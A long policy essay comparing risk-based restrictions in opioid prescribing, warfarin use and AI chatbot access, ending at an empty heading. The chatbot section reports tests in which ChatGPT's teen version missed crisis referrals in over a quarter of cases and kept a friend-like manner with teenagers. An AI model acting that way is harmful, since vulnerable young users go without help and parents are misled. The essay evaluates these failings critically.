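Doctors seem able to take some of these differences into account. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2020), in *How Do Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce Opioid Prescribing?*, studied a Kentucky law that made doctors check a patient's record in a state database before prescribing. Most of the resulting fall in prescribing came from the nuisance of checking rather than from what doctors learned. But it didn't deter them from prescribing to the patients who would benefit most. A cutoff based only on predicted risk can't exempt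 those patients, because it doesn't account for benefit.

*The economics of pain management* (Kilby, 2016) estimated the total losses from restricting opioids by comparing US states that introduced prescription-monitoring laws at different times. The laws reduced opioid overdose deaths by about 12%, a benefit that Kilby valued at $7.3 billion a year. They also led to more pain among hospital patients, more missed work and higher medical spending, and the extra spending and lost wages came to about $12.1 billion a year. Kilby describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says only that gains and losses are of the same order of magnitude. Both figures are incomplete, since the losses leave out pain itself and the benefit counts only lives saved. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients lose little when they go without opioids.

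### Why a high risk may not be a preventable one

The simulation's other large assumption is that refusing a prescription prevents every bad outcome. A model trained only on patients who received an opioid can't test this. It predicts a patient's risk *with* the drug, which combines their baseline risk with whatever the drug adds. Only the added part is preventable by refusing. If r₁ is a patient's risk with the drug and r₀ is their risk without it, refusal pays when

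(r₁ − r₀) × C_A > C_H.

Suppose one patient has just left prison and has used heroin before. This patient's risk is 30% with a prescription and 28% without one. A second patient has no such history, and has a risk of 8% with a prescription and 2% without.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the drug (r₁) | 30% | 8% |
| Risk without it (r₀) | 28% | 2% |
| Risk that refusal removes | 2 points | 6 points |
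| Value of removing it, at $450,000 per outcome | $9,000 | $27,000 |

If going without the prescription would cost each patient $20,000, a doctor should prescribe to the first patient and refuse the second. A policy that refused everyone above 10% would do the opposite.

The first patient is invented, but in the Rhode Island data, release from prison in the previous year was the strongest risk factor, nearly doubling the odds of a bad outcome. Some of those people would presumably have had a bad outcome even if they had been refused opioids. Hastings and colleagues also counted heroin poisoning as a bad outcome. If refusal prevented only half the bad outcomes in the riskiest tenth, the break-even cost of going without would fall from $104,850 to about $52,400.

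Kilby returned to the problem in *Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting Opioid Use Disorder using Machine Learning*, a 2021 paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. Kilby built a model to imitate NarxCare, a commercial system that shows American doctors a risk score for each patient, and trained it on the insurance claims of about 7 million people insured through an employer. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes the research.

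Only 11% of patients with scores in the top 1% had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, as did fewer than 5% of those in the top 5%. Under Hastings and colleagues' rule and their figure of $450,000, refusing the top 1% would be worthwhile only if going without cost less than $49,500 per patient. For the top 5%, it would have to cost less than $22,500. These shares are lower than in Rhode Island partly because opioid use disorder is rarer among people with employer insurance. The rarer a condition is, the more false alarms a model of given accuracy raises for each true case.

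Kilby also found a more basic problem, which better prediction wouldn't solve. Kilby told WIRED that there was "no correlation whatsoever" between a patient's risk score and how much their risk would fall if they went without the drug. The model tended to flag people who had accumulated many risk factors over a lifetime, including some who had taken opioids for years with no reported problem. It tended to rate people with short medical records as safe, although some of them may have been in more danger from a first prescription. 56% of the people with opioid use disorder in the data had developed it before their first prescription, so refusing them one could not have prevented it.

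Baseline risk and treatment effect can still be related in settings other than Kilby's. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) plotted the two against each other in five datasets. The relationship varied, but effects were generally larger for people at higher risk, so choosing people by risk should usually beat choosing them at random. Risk still left much of the variation in effects unexplained.

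The relationship between baseline risk and added risk can take different shapes. Suppose a drug doubles everyone's odds of harm. A baseline risk of 1% rises to about 2%, 50% rises to 67%, and 90% rises to 95%. The added risk is 1 point, 17 points and 5 points, so it is largest in the middle. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) includes scenarios with a constant odds ratio like this one, as well as effects that grow or shrink as baseline risk rises. A doctor can't tell which of these applies from someone's baseline risk.

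Selby and colleagues found that models that try to predict treatment effects directly, which would be the obvious remedy, are less often credible. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* also found that choosing people by their estimated treatment effects had mixed success at best. Much of the work in this field still predicts who will develop a problem. For example, *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm*, by Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues, predicts new opioid use disorder among patients in Florida.

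*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that there can be good moral reasons to put people at high baseline risk first, even when others would gain more. That is persuasive for handing out tutoring or financial aid. It doesn't carry over to refusing painkillers, because putting the patients at highest risk first would mean refusing them first.

### Blood thinners, where one trait raises both benefit and harm

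Doctors have data on both the benefits and harms of treating atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The condition makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin slows blood clotting, which lowers that risk but can cause serious bleeding, including in the brain.

Doctors estimate the risks of stroke and bleeding with separate scores. *Can We Predict Individual Combined Benefit and Harm of Therapy?* (Li, Thabane and colleagues, 2016) sets out what goes into each. High blood pressure, older age and a previous stroke raise both the main stroke score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, and the main bleeding score, HAS-BLED. A man of 78 with high blood pressure and a previous stroke gets 5 of a possible 9 points for stroke from those facts alone. The same facts give him 3 points for bleeding, which researchers often treat as high risk. A doctor who looked only at the bleeding score might withhold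 warfarin from him, although he is among the patients most at risk of the strokes it prevents.

To combine the two sides, researchers calculate a net clinical benefit. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, it is

strokes prevented − 1.5 × brain bleeds caused.

The weight of 1.5 reflects the view that a brain bleed is worse than an ordinary stroke. If a drug prevents 2 strokes and causes 1 brain bleed among 100 patients in a year, its net benefit is 0.5. A weight of 2.5 would make the net benefit −0.5, and the drug would look harmful. Li and colleagues object that the weight is arbitrary and that the formula leaves out bleeding in the stomach and gut.

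Strokes from clots are much more common than bleeding into the brain. In *Net clinical benefit of warfarin in individuals with atrial fibrillation*, Allan, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) followed 70,206 people in England for a median of 2.2 years and counted 7,005 strokes from clots and 906 from bleeding. Some of these people took warfarin, which would have reduced the number of strokes from clots and increased the number from bleeding. The difference in frequency helps explain how a drug that makes brain bleeds more likely can still do more good than harm.

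But a high bleeding score can identify people whom warfarin harms on balance. *The safety and efficacy of vitamin K antagonist in atrial fibrillation patients* examined warfarin-type drugs in people who had already bled from an ulcer, and weighted each stroke or bleed by how much it raised the risk of death. Among patients at high risk of stroke, the drugs prevented the equivalent of 4.41 strokes per 100 patients a year if the bleeding score was below 3, and had no clear net benefit if it was 3 or more. Among patients with a bleeding score of 3 or more, whatever their stroke risk, the drugs did net harm, equivalent to 2.76 extra strokes per 100 patients a year.

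But how well doctors controlled the dose made a larger difference. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests to show whether the drug is thinning their blood by the right amount. When patients were in the target range at least 65% of the time, treatment prevented the equivalent of 5.14 strokes per 100 patients a year. When they were in range less than 55% of the time, it caused the equivalent of 10.33. Sicker patients may be harder to keep in range, so better monitoring might not close the whole gap. Even so, a doctor who looked only at these patients' bleeding scores would miss how well their dose was controlled, which can change whether treatment helps or harms them.

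Newer blood thinners are a real counterpart to the safer version in the invented example. *Net clinical benefit of oral anticoagulants in Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* compared several options with no blood thinner. A positive number means the option was better than no blood thinner.

| Stroke score | Warfarin | Well-controlled warfarin | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | −0.17 | −0.33 | 1.18 |
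| 2 | −1.97 | −0.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 or more | 0.38 | 2.63 | 2.19 |

If ordinary warfarin were the only choice, a doctor using these figures would withhold treatment from a patient with a score of 2. With the newer drugs, withholding is no longer clearly right, but the estimate of 0.31 is too uncertain to show that they help such a patient. For patients with a score of 3 or more, treatment helps on average, and both the newer drugs and well-controlled warfarin do far better than warfarin as patients usually take it.

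Among patients with a score of 3 or more, warfarin had a net benefit of 2.61 for women and −2.17 for men. Warfarin also did worse at a score of 2 than at 0–1, although patients with higher scores have more strokes to prevent. These irregularities may arise because doctors chose who received each drug.

Li and colleagues' own data show how that can happen. They compared 4,537 warfarin users in Colorado with as many non-users. Warfarin users had more major bleeding and fewer deaths, but no clear reduction in strokes, which the drug is meant to prevent. The users had higher stroke scores to begin with, so a simple comparison makes warfarin look worse at preventing strokes than it is. It also makes warfarin look safer than it is, because non-users in the earlier half of the data were more likely to have had a major bleed before. That difference suggests doctors were already withholding warfarin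 from some patients they thought likely to bleed.

A doctor can change several of the items in the bleeding score, including high blood pressure, heavy drinking, other medicines that promote bleeding and poor control of the warfarin dose. Correcting these lowers the expected harm without reducing the benefit, so the doctor should recalculate the net benefit afterwards, before deciding whether to withhold the drug.

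## Uniform dose limits in opioid prescribing and what followed

Doctors who prescribe warfarin try to weigh a patient's risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. The opioid limits that some American states, insurers and health systems adopted in the 2010s were based only on the size of the dose. The dose was measured in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a scale for comparing opioids of different strengths. A milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 MME, so a patient who takes a 10 mg tablet twice a day is on 30 MME a day.

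### How advice became a limit

In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline for primary care doctors who treat chronic pain. *Opioid Dose Trajectories and Associations With Mortality, Opioid Use Disorder* (Binswanger, Shetterly and colleagues, 2022) summarises its advice on dose. Doctors should reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day or more, and should avoid raising it to 90 or more. For patients already on high doses, the guideline advised a taper, or gradual reduction, if the benefits no longer outweighed the harms.

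There were good reasons for caution. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), the agency's later revision, cites studies in which patients on 50 to 100 MME had 1.9 to 4.6 times the overdose risk of patients on less than 20 MME, and patients on 100 MME or more had 2.0 to 8.9 times the risk. Doses of 50 to 90 MME relieved pain only very slightly better than lower doses and did no more for patients' ability to function.

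The risk rises continuously with dose, so no dose separates safe prescriptions from dangerous ones. Among veterans with chronic pain who died of an opioid overdose, the median prescribed dose was 60 morphine milligram equivalents (MME). A ceiling of 90 MME would have left at least half of those prescriptions unchanged.

The guideline was voluntary, but about half of US states passed laws based on it that limited first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less, and many insurers and pharmacies set similar limits. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) reports that some states and health systems also set strict dose limits with few exceptions. Dowell and colleagues describe what followed as misapplication of the guideline. Doctors cut doses quickly without their patients' agreement, stopped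 prescriptions abruptly or dismissed patients. Some applied the thresholds to people with cancer, whom the guideline had excluded. The CDC now says these practices contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdoses and suicidal behaviour.

*Opioid deprescribing* (Langford and Chiu, 2025) helps explain why doctors went further than the guideline recommended. Regulators and auditors review opioid prescriptions, so doctors fear doing something wrong, and some stop treating patients who take opioids. The incentives also favor tapering. If a patient on 120 MME overdoses, the prescription is on record, but regulators are unlikely to learn of a patient who spends the year after a taper in bed.

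Some limits predated the guideline, including the cap of 120 opioid tablets a month that Colorado's Medicaid programme introduced in August 2014. Binswanger and colleagues followed long-term opioid patients in three health systems from that date. In a Colorado system that serves many poor people, doses fell steeply over a year for 65.9% of patients, compared with 17.9% in another Colorado system that combines insurance and care. The researchers suggest that Medicaid's limits may explain some of the difference. If so, the limits most affected the patients least able to pay for other treatment.

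National death rates can't show whether any of this helped. US opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012 and fell faster after 2016. Langford and Chiu report that opioid use has declined in many countries without a consistent fall in opioid deaths, probably in part because potent synthetic opioids such as fentanyl became easier to get. Researchers have to follow individual patients to learn whether lower doses protected them.

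### The 2019 warning and the 2022 revision

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that reducing opioids suddenly or rapidly in physically dependent patients could cause withdrawal, worse pain, serious distress and thoughts of suicide. The agency also required new labels with instructions for doctors to taper doses gradually and adapt the taper to each patient.

The CDC's 2022 revision removed specific doses from its main recommendations. Several of the agency's expert advisers had warned that a number there would come to be seen as absolute. The supporting text still advises doctors to pause and reassess before reaching 50 MME, because the advisers thought doctors needed benchmarks.

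The revision also has one recommendation for starting an opioid or raising the dose and another for patients who already take opioids. Under the second, doctors should count avoiding the risks of a taper among the benefits of continuing. Patients who have taken opioids for a year or more are likely to tolerate cuts of 10% a month or less better than faster cuts. The CDC also told insurers, health systems and medical boards not to turn the guideline into rigid standards, but it cannot repeal rules that they or state legislatures had already made.

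Some of the advisers worried about the opposite mistake, that doctors who heard too much about the dangers of tapering might leave patients on doses that could kill them. Whether that worry is justified depends on what happens to patients whose doses fall.

### What happened when doses fell

Larochelle and colleagues examined American insurance claims from 2010 to 2018. They found 199,836 people who had taken a steady dose of at least 50 MME for six months, and excluded anyone with cancer or signs of opioid misuse. Some people qualified more than once, which gave 415,123 episodes of stable treatment. They counted a taper when the dose fell by at least 15% for two months in a row.

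Over the next 11 months, an estimated 0.96% of patients on a stable dose would have an opioid overdose or a suicide event (including suicidal thoughts that came to medical attention), compared with 1.10% of patients whose dose was tapered. The difference, 0.15 percentage points before rounding, is about one extra event for every 670 people. Stopping abruptly was associated with a larger increase of 0.33 points, but too few patients stopped this way to rule out no difference.

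The average conceals a pattern by starting dose.

| Starting dose (MME a day) | Stable dose: overdose or suicide event | Taper: overdose or suicide event | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–89 | 0.69% | 0.62% | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.10) |
| 90–199 | 1.02% | 1.23% | +0.21 (0.02 to 0.40) |
| 200 or more | 1.25% | 1.64% | +0.39 (0.15 to 0.64) |

A ceiling of 90 MME forces reductions on everyone above it, the patients for whom tapering went worst. It requires no change for patients in the first row, who had no clear increase in events when their doses fell. If tapering caused the difference, requiring 10,000 people on 200 MME or more to taper would lead to about 39 additional events in less than a year.

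The table also shows why the ceiling seemed sensible. Among patients on stable doses, those on 200 MME or more had nearly twice the event rate of those on 50 to 89. But this compares different patients, so it doesn't show what happens when one patient's dose is lowered. Patients on the highest doses may already have been in worse pain or more depressed, as adverse selection would predict, and a lower dose would not cure either condition. Kilby's risk scores had the same problem, because they identified patients in danger but not which patients would be safer if refused opioids.

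Judging by the intervals, the gap between the lowest and highest dose groups is too wide to be due to chance, although the two upper groups may not differ from each other. Larochelle and colleagues didn't know why each dose was reduced. Their tapers include some that patients asked for, so the average may understate the harm of a taper imposed by a rule. The study didn't measure pain, so a taper may have harmed even patients on 50 to 89 MME in ways the study couldn't detect. Insurance claims also miss anyone who died without reaching medical care, as many people who die by suicide do.

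*Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes one attempt to fill that last gap, a study of Americans with a history of pain who died by suicide after their opioid doses had fallen. The researchers plan to reconstruct what happened with the help of bereaved relatives and friends.

Other studies found larger increases. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli and colleagues, 2021) used the same claims data as Larochelle and colleagues and a similar definition of long-term treatment. It found that tapering was associated with 1.3 times the rate of overdoses and 2.4 times the rate of suicide attempts. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) expected patients to recover after the difficult first year, and tested this in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*.

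Researchers compared outcomes for 19,377 patients during a period of stable dosing before a taper with outcomes for the same patients in the second year after it began. Emergency visits and hospital admissions for overdose, withdrawal or alcohol intoxication rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients a year, or 1.57 times the earlier rate after adjustment. Mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4 per 100 patients a year, or 1.52 times the earlier rate after adjustment. Among patients who had started on 300 MME or more, mental health crises were 2.54 times as frequent as before.

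Comparing patients with themselves accounts for differences that stay fixed, such as sex or a long-standing illness, but not for changes, such as a divorce or a new addiction, that led to both the taper and the crisis. The design also makes the earlier period look safer than it was, because to be included, every patient had to survive it and keep a steady dose for at least a year, which people in serious trouble often fail to do.

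Fenton and colleagues also grouped the patients by their dose at the start of the second year. Each ratio below compares that year with the period before the taper.

| Dose compared with the original | Mental health crisis: ratio (95% interval) | Overdose: ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped completely | 1.17 (0.91–1.50) | 0.86 (0.62–1.20) |
| 1–49% | 1.58 (1.26–1.97) | 1.07 (0.82–1.39) |
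| 50–84% | 1.77 (1.43–2.19) | 1.86 (1.46–2.37) |
| 85–114% | 1.59 (1.23–2.06) | 1.93 (1.43–2.62) |

Patients who stopped and stayed off opioids had no clear increase in overdoses, while overdoses nearly doubled among those whose doses had returned to about where they started. Some of this pattern may be explained by tolerance, the body's adaptation to a drug. Tolerance falls when the dose is lowered, so a patient who suddenly goes back to an old dose can overdose on it. But the patients who managed to stop were probably those coping best, so the table can't show that others would have done as well if their doctors had pushed them to stop.

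### Evidence that tapering can protect patients

The clearest result in the other direction comes from patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025) studied 12,866 of its patients in Southern California who had recently reached six months on at least 50 MME a day. Of these, 7,372 began a taper within the next three months, and 33 of them overdosed in the following year. Among the 5,494 who didn't begin one, 42 overdosed. After adjustment, the overdose rate among those who tapered was about half the rate among the rest (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% interval 0.33 to 0.82).

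Patients who tapered had started on higher doses, with a median of 87 MME compared with 69, which makes the result more impressive. But it is based on 75 patients who overdosed, 13 of them fatally. Zhou and colleagues also didn't count suicide attempts or mental health crises, which account for much of the harm in the other studies, so tapering could have increased those harms even if it reduced overdoses.

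Binswanger and colleagues found more mixed results among 3,913 patients. Those with steeply falling doses went from an average of 70 MME to 11 over a year. Afterwards, they received new diagnoses of opioid use disorder at 0.40 times the rate of patients on fairly stable doses, a substantial benefit if real. They also left their health plan at 1.66 times the rate of the stable group. Patients angry about a taper may go elsewhere, and those who leave may lose treatment for their other illnesses. Deaths and overdoses did not clearly differ between the groups, but there were only 61 overdoses in the whole study, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

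Patients who choose to taper tend to do well. *Outcomes of an opioid reduction tool among patients with chronic noncancer pain* followed patients whose general practices and pharmacies gave them individual taper plans. Their median dose fell from 40 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) to 15.2 in three months, while their pain stayed about the same. But the practices had approached 366 patients, of whom 116 agreed to taper, and the study included only 27. The median starting dose was also below 50 MME, so these results are little evidence of how someone on 200 MME who doesn't want to taper would fare.

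### Why the results differ

Doctors often reduce a dose because something has already gone wrong. A patient who is becoming addicted is more likely to have their dose cut and more likely to overdose, whether or not the cut does any harm. Larochelle and colleagues excluded patients with recorded signs of misuse and found a smaller increase in risk than earlier studies had, such as one of Oregon's Medicaid programme in which tapering was associated with 4.5 times the risk of suicide. This suggests that confounding explains much of the earlier results. It may also explain some of the remaining increase, because doctors don't record every suspicion of misuse.

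Confounding can also make tapering look safer than it is. Some of the Kaiser patients may have tapered because an injury was healing or an operation had worked. Those patients would have been less likely to overdose even without tapering.

Tapering also looks safer than it is if researchers classify patients as having tapered only after two months of smaller prescriptions, because anyone who dies in the first month can't enter the taper group. Larochelle and colleagues dealt with this by entering three copies of each episode in the analysis, one each for the strategies of tapering, stopping abruptly and staying on a stable dose. They dropped a copy once the patient's prescriptions no longer fitted its strategy. An early overdose therefore counted under every strategy the patient could still have been following.

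In the National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025), an expert committee considered running its own tapering study but decided against it. After commissioning a review of 31 observational studies, the committee concluded that another was unlikely to settle the question of tapering's effects. One of the reviewed studies, an unpublished analysis of 207,204 veterans, found a 23% higher death rate after large dose reductions, no difference after small ones, and no difference in suicide after either. But its results changed considerably when different reasonable methods were used.

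If doctors in all such studies tended to taper patients who were already in trouble, pooling the results wouldn't remove that bias, however many patients were included. In the systematic review *Interventions to safely and effectively reduce (taper) use of opioids*, Hill and colleagues (2026) judged that pooling wasn't appropriate for the studies they had found. Many had no comparison group, followed patients only briefly or lost contact with a large share of them.

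**New and established users.** The Kaiser patients had only just reached six months at a high dose, whereas those in Fenton and colleagues' study had been on one for at least a year. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because about three in ten of the Kaiser patients had taken opioids continuously for over a year, presumably at lower doses for some of that time. Still, research within a single health system also suggests that duration matters. Dowell and colleagues cite a study in which stopping opioids carried a greater risk of overdose or suicide for patients who had taken them longer. Larochelle and colleagues report estimates from veterans of 1.7 to 6.8 times the risk, depending on how long treatment had lasted. People who stay on opioids for years differ in other ways too, but duration is the best-supported explanation.

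Zhou and colleagues credit Kaiser's programme for safer opioid prescribing. They may be right, but their study can't show it, because all the patients, whether or not they tapered, were in the same health system. The best evidence for supporting patients through a taper comes from a small randomised trial of a programme that combined tapering with psychiatric advice and 18 weekly meetings on motivation and managing pain. Dowell and colleagues report that pain interfered less with the lives of patients offered the programme than with those of patients in usual care, and that the benefit lasted to the 34-week follow-up. The trial was far too small to detect a difference in overdoses.

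Agnoli and colleagues found that each additional 10 percentage points in a patient's fastest monthly dose reduction was associated with 9% more overdoses and 18% more mental health crises. *Association of Opioid Dose Reduction With Opioid Overdose and Opioid Use Disorder* (DiPrete, Ranapurwala and colleagues, 2022) followed 19,443 privately insured patients in North Carolina who took at least 90 MME a day. Patients who had a rapid reduction, defined as more than 10% a week, went on to overdose at 1.43 times the rate of the others in the first year, a difference that could be chance, and at 1.95 times the rate in years two to four.

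Patients with gradual reductions had the fewest bad outcomes for the first six to nine months, but not afterwards. From the second year, overdose risk was lowest among those whose doses had never fallen, higher after gradual reductions and highest after rapid ones. Slowing a taper may therefore reduce the early harm without removing the later risk. At Kaiser, patients whose first cut was 20% to 40%, which the CDC would consider fast, had an overdose rate 0.40 times that of patients who didn't taper. That group had only 12 overdoses, too few to establish that faster is better, but the result is one more sign that the right speed depends on how long someone has taken the drug.

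Randomised trials would avoid most of these problems. The National Academies committee counted 14 such trials under way in June 2024. They should show how tapering affects pain and daily life, but most are too small to detect a difference in deaths. They also enrol only patients willing to let chance decide whether or how they taper, while a compulsory limit applies mainly to patients who are unwilling to do so.

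### Why removing a treatment differs from not starting it

The SPACE trial is the best evidence on whether to start patients on opioids. Krebs and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned patients with chronic back pain, or arthritis pain in the hip or knee, to opioids or to other medicines. After a year, opioids had improved patients' ability to function no more than the other medicines had. According to Dowell and colleagues, it is the only trial to have compared opioids with other medicines over a full year. Its result is a good reason for doctors to try other treatments first.

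The trial by Krebs and colleagues doesn't show that a patient who has taken opioids for six years should stop. It didn't enrol people who were already on long-term opioids, so nobody in it had to give up a drug their body had adapted to. Having to stop an opioid means losing whatever relief it brings, just as never starting one does, but it also leads to withdrawal, lower tolerance and possibly the temptation to buy drugs on the street.

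Suppose an opioid brings a patient 8 units of wellbeing a year and an expected harm of 10. The patient would have been better off never starting, and each further year costs 2 units. Now suppose that stopping has a one-off cost *w*. Over *T* years, stopping helps only if

2*T* > *w*.

If *w* is 5 units, it takes more than two and a half years for stopping to leave the patient better off. A rapid taper against the patient's wishes might do 15 units of harm, which would take seven and a half years to make up. A slow taper with good support might do 1 unit of harm, which would take six months. It can therefore be true that a patient should never have started opioids, should stop if offered the slow taper, and should continue if the only alternative is the rapid one.

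The harm from tapering may also persist. Fenton and colleagues found more crises up to two years after tapers began, and the excess overdoses in North Carolina continued into the fourth year. If tapering causes even part of this, its benefits may never make up for the harm to some patients. This is also a reason for caution about starting opioids, since each new long-term prescription may create a patient who can't easily stop.

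Two Australian restrictions on opioids affected patients differently. Langford and Chiu report that after the government moved codeine, a weak opioid, into a more restrictive legal category, sales, prescriptions and calls to a poisons centre all fell, with little or no rise in prescriptions for other opioids. In 2020 the government tightened the rules for subsidised opioids, requiring smaller packs, fewer repeat prescriptions and more paperwork for doctors. Use of subsidised opioids fell, but one in three people with chronic pain reported trouble getting their ongoing prescriptions. These outcomes aren't directly comparable, and some codeine users were surely dependent too, but the codeine restriction covered many people who took the drug only occasionally, while much of the burden of the 2020 rules fell on people who took opioids continuously.

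A legislature could try to account for this difference by applying a dose limit only to patients who are starting treatment. That would avoid forced tapers but still deny a high dose to some people for whom it is worth the risk. The law would also need to define "starting treatment" carefully. Suppose the woman with back pain has taken 120 MME for six years when her doctor retires. If the law counted her first prescription from the next doctor as starting treatment, the limit could cut her off overnight. The CDC now asks insurers and health systems not to penalise doctors who take on patients like her.

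## Bans and age limits on AI chatbots

Most limits on chatbots sort users by age, much as a ceiling on opioid doses sorts patients by dose. A company can act on age more easily than on loneliness or depression, but it has to find out how old its users are. An age limit also doesn't protect a forty-year-old man who talks to a chatbot every night after his divorce, though it lets him keep whatever benefit he gets from it.

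### What companies block

Character.AI made the most sweeping change. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). In the meantime, it limited teenagers to two hours a day and then lowered that cap. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the change affected about 2 million people, or 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. The age limit remains in force.

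Character.AI said it was responding partly to concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the conversation itself is harmful, better filters won't remove the risk, and a rule that does will also stop harmless conversations.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, notes that they can get around the age limit by signing up with a false age, and that some apparently still get in. The teenagers most attached to their characters have the most reason to lie, so the limit probably keeps out casual users more reliably than dependent ones.

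OpenAI gives users it estimates to be under 18 a more limited version of its chatbot instead of excluding them. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the model that makes this estimate from a user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and their patterns of use. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 version, which limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, extreme dieting content, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. An adult given this version by mistake can verify their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

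Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would then place 45 adults in the teen version, a third of everyone there, and leave 10 minors in the adult version. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates. Catching more minors with the same model would mean misplacing more adults, some of whom won't want to show their faces to a company. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit account in which a user gave up a platform after it asked for a face check, for fear of being hacked or identified.

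Since August 2026 the under-18 version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it adds study tools, break reminders and extra alerts for parents who have linked their accounts. ChatGPT is also not supposed to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Because OpenAI changed the product for teenagers instead of excluding them, a lonely fifteen-year-old can still talk to ChatGPT, but no longer to Character.AI's chatbots.

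Changing the product helps only if the changes work. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. It tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to make a crisis referral in more than one in four cases where the testers thought one was warranted, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim.

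Parental alerts also failed. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes testers who posed as teenagers and discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. The testers received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. That fits both OpenAI's explanation and the institute's view that alerts depend on an account's history. Under either explanation, parents who had just linked an account could have wrongly believed they would be alerted to a crisis.

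OpenAI's reply doesn't seem to explain the missed referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT tells the teenager rather than on a parent's settings. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so its harsh verdict is somewhat more credible.

In late October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). The company planned to start introducing this limit within weeks. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Adds Stricter Limits For Teens Asking About Firearms*, it covers questions that appear "harmless". A teenager who hunts with a parent or is writing a crime story will lose some useful answers. But the people at risk are mostly not the teenagers asking, so we can't judge the rule only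 by whether those teenagers benefit overall. ChatGPT will also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks.

### What the law covers

American laws and bills differ in whom they restrict and in what they do for adults.

| Rule | Status | Whom it restricts | Effect on vulnerable adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | No users; companies take on duties | Crisis procedures cover all ages |
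| Illinois's AI therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Companies and therapists | Takes away some AI therapy |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in October 2025 | Under-18s | Adults must prove their age |
| CHAT Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in 2025 | Under-18s without a parent's consent | Adults must prove their age |

California's law requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes directing users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and protect them from sexual content. The man with the chatbot would get a crisis number if he mentioned suicide, but the law wouldn't require a reminder to stop at 2 a.m. because he is an adult.

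State limits on AI therapy also affect adults. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and therapists there may use AI for paperwork but not to talk to clients in their place. Nevada bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. These laws protect people from mistaking a chatbot for a clinician, but they depend heavily on how a company describes its product. A company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression may have to leave Illinois, while a general-purpose assistant can stay even though people may use it for the same purpose. The laws could therefore push some distressed adults away from chatbots designed to treat them and toward general-purpose ones.

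The GUARD Act would bar minors from chatbots that simulate human relationships, while the CHAT Act would let minors use them with a parent's consent. Neither bill had become law by August 2026, when Ambrose (2026) counted several federal chatbot bills and nearly 100 state bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. A third federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let parents set time limits and turn off push notifications.

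Lawmakers may soon have to address harms to adults too. In Watwe's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, the lawyer Meetali Jain predicts that the next wave of lawsuits will focus on those harms.

### The case for banning companions for minors

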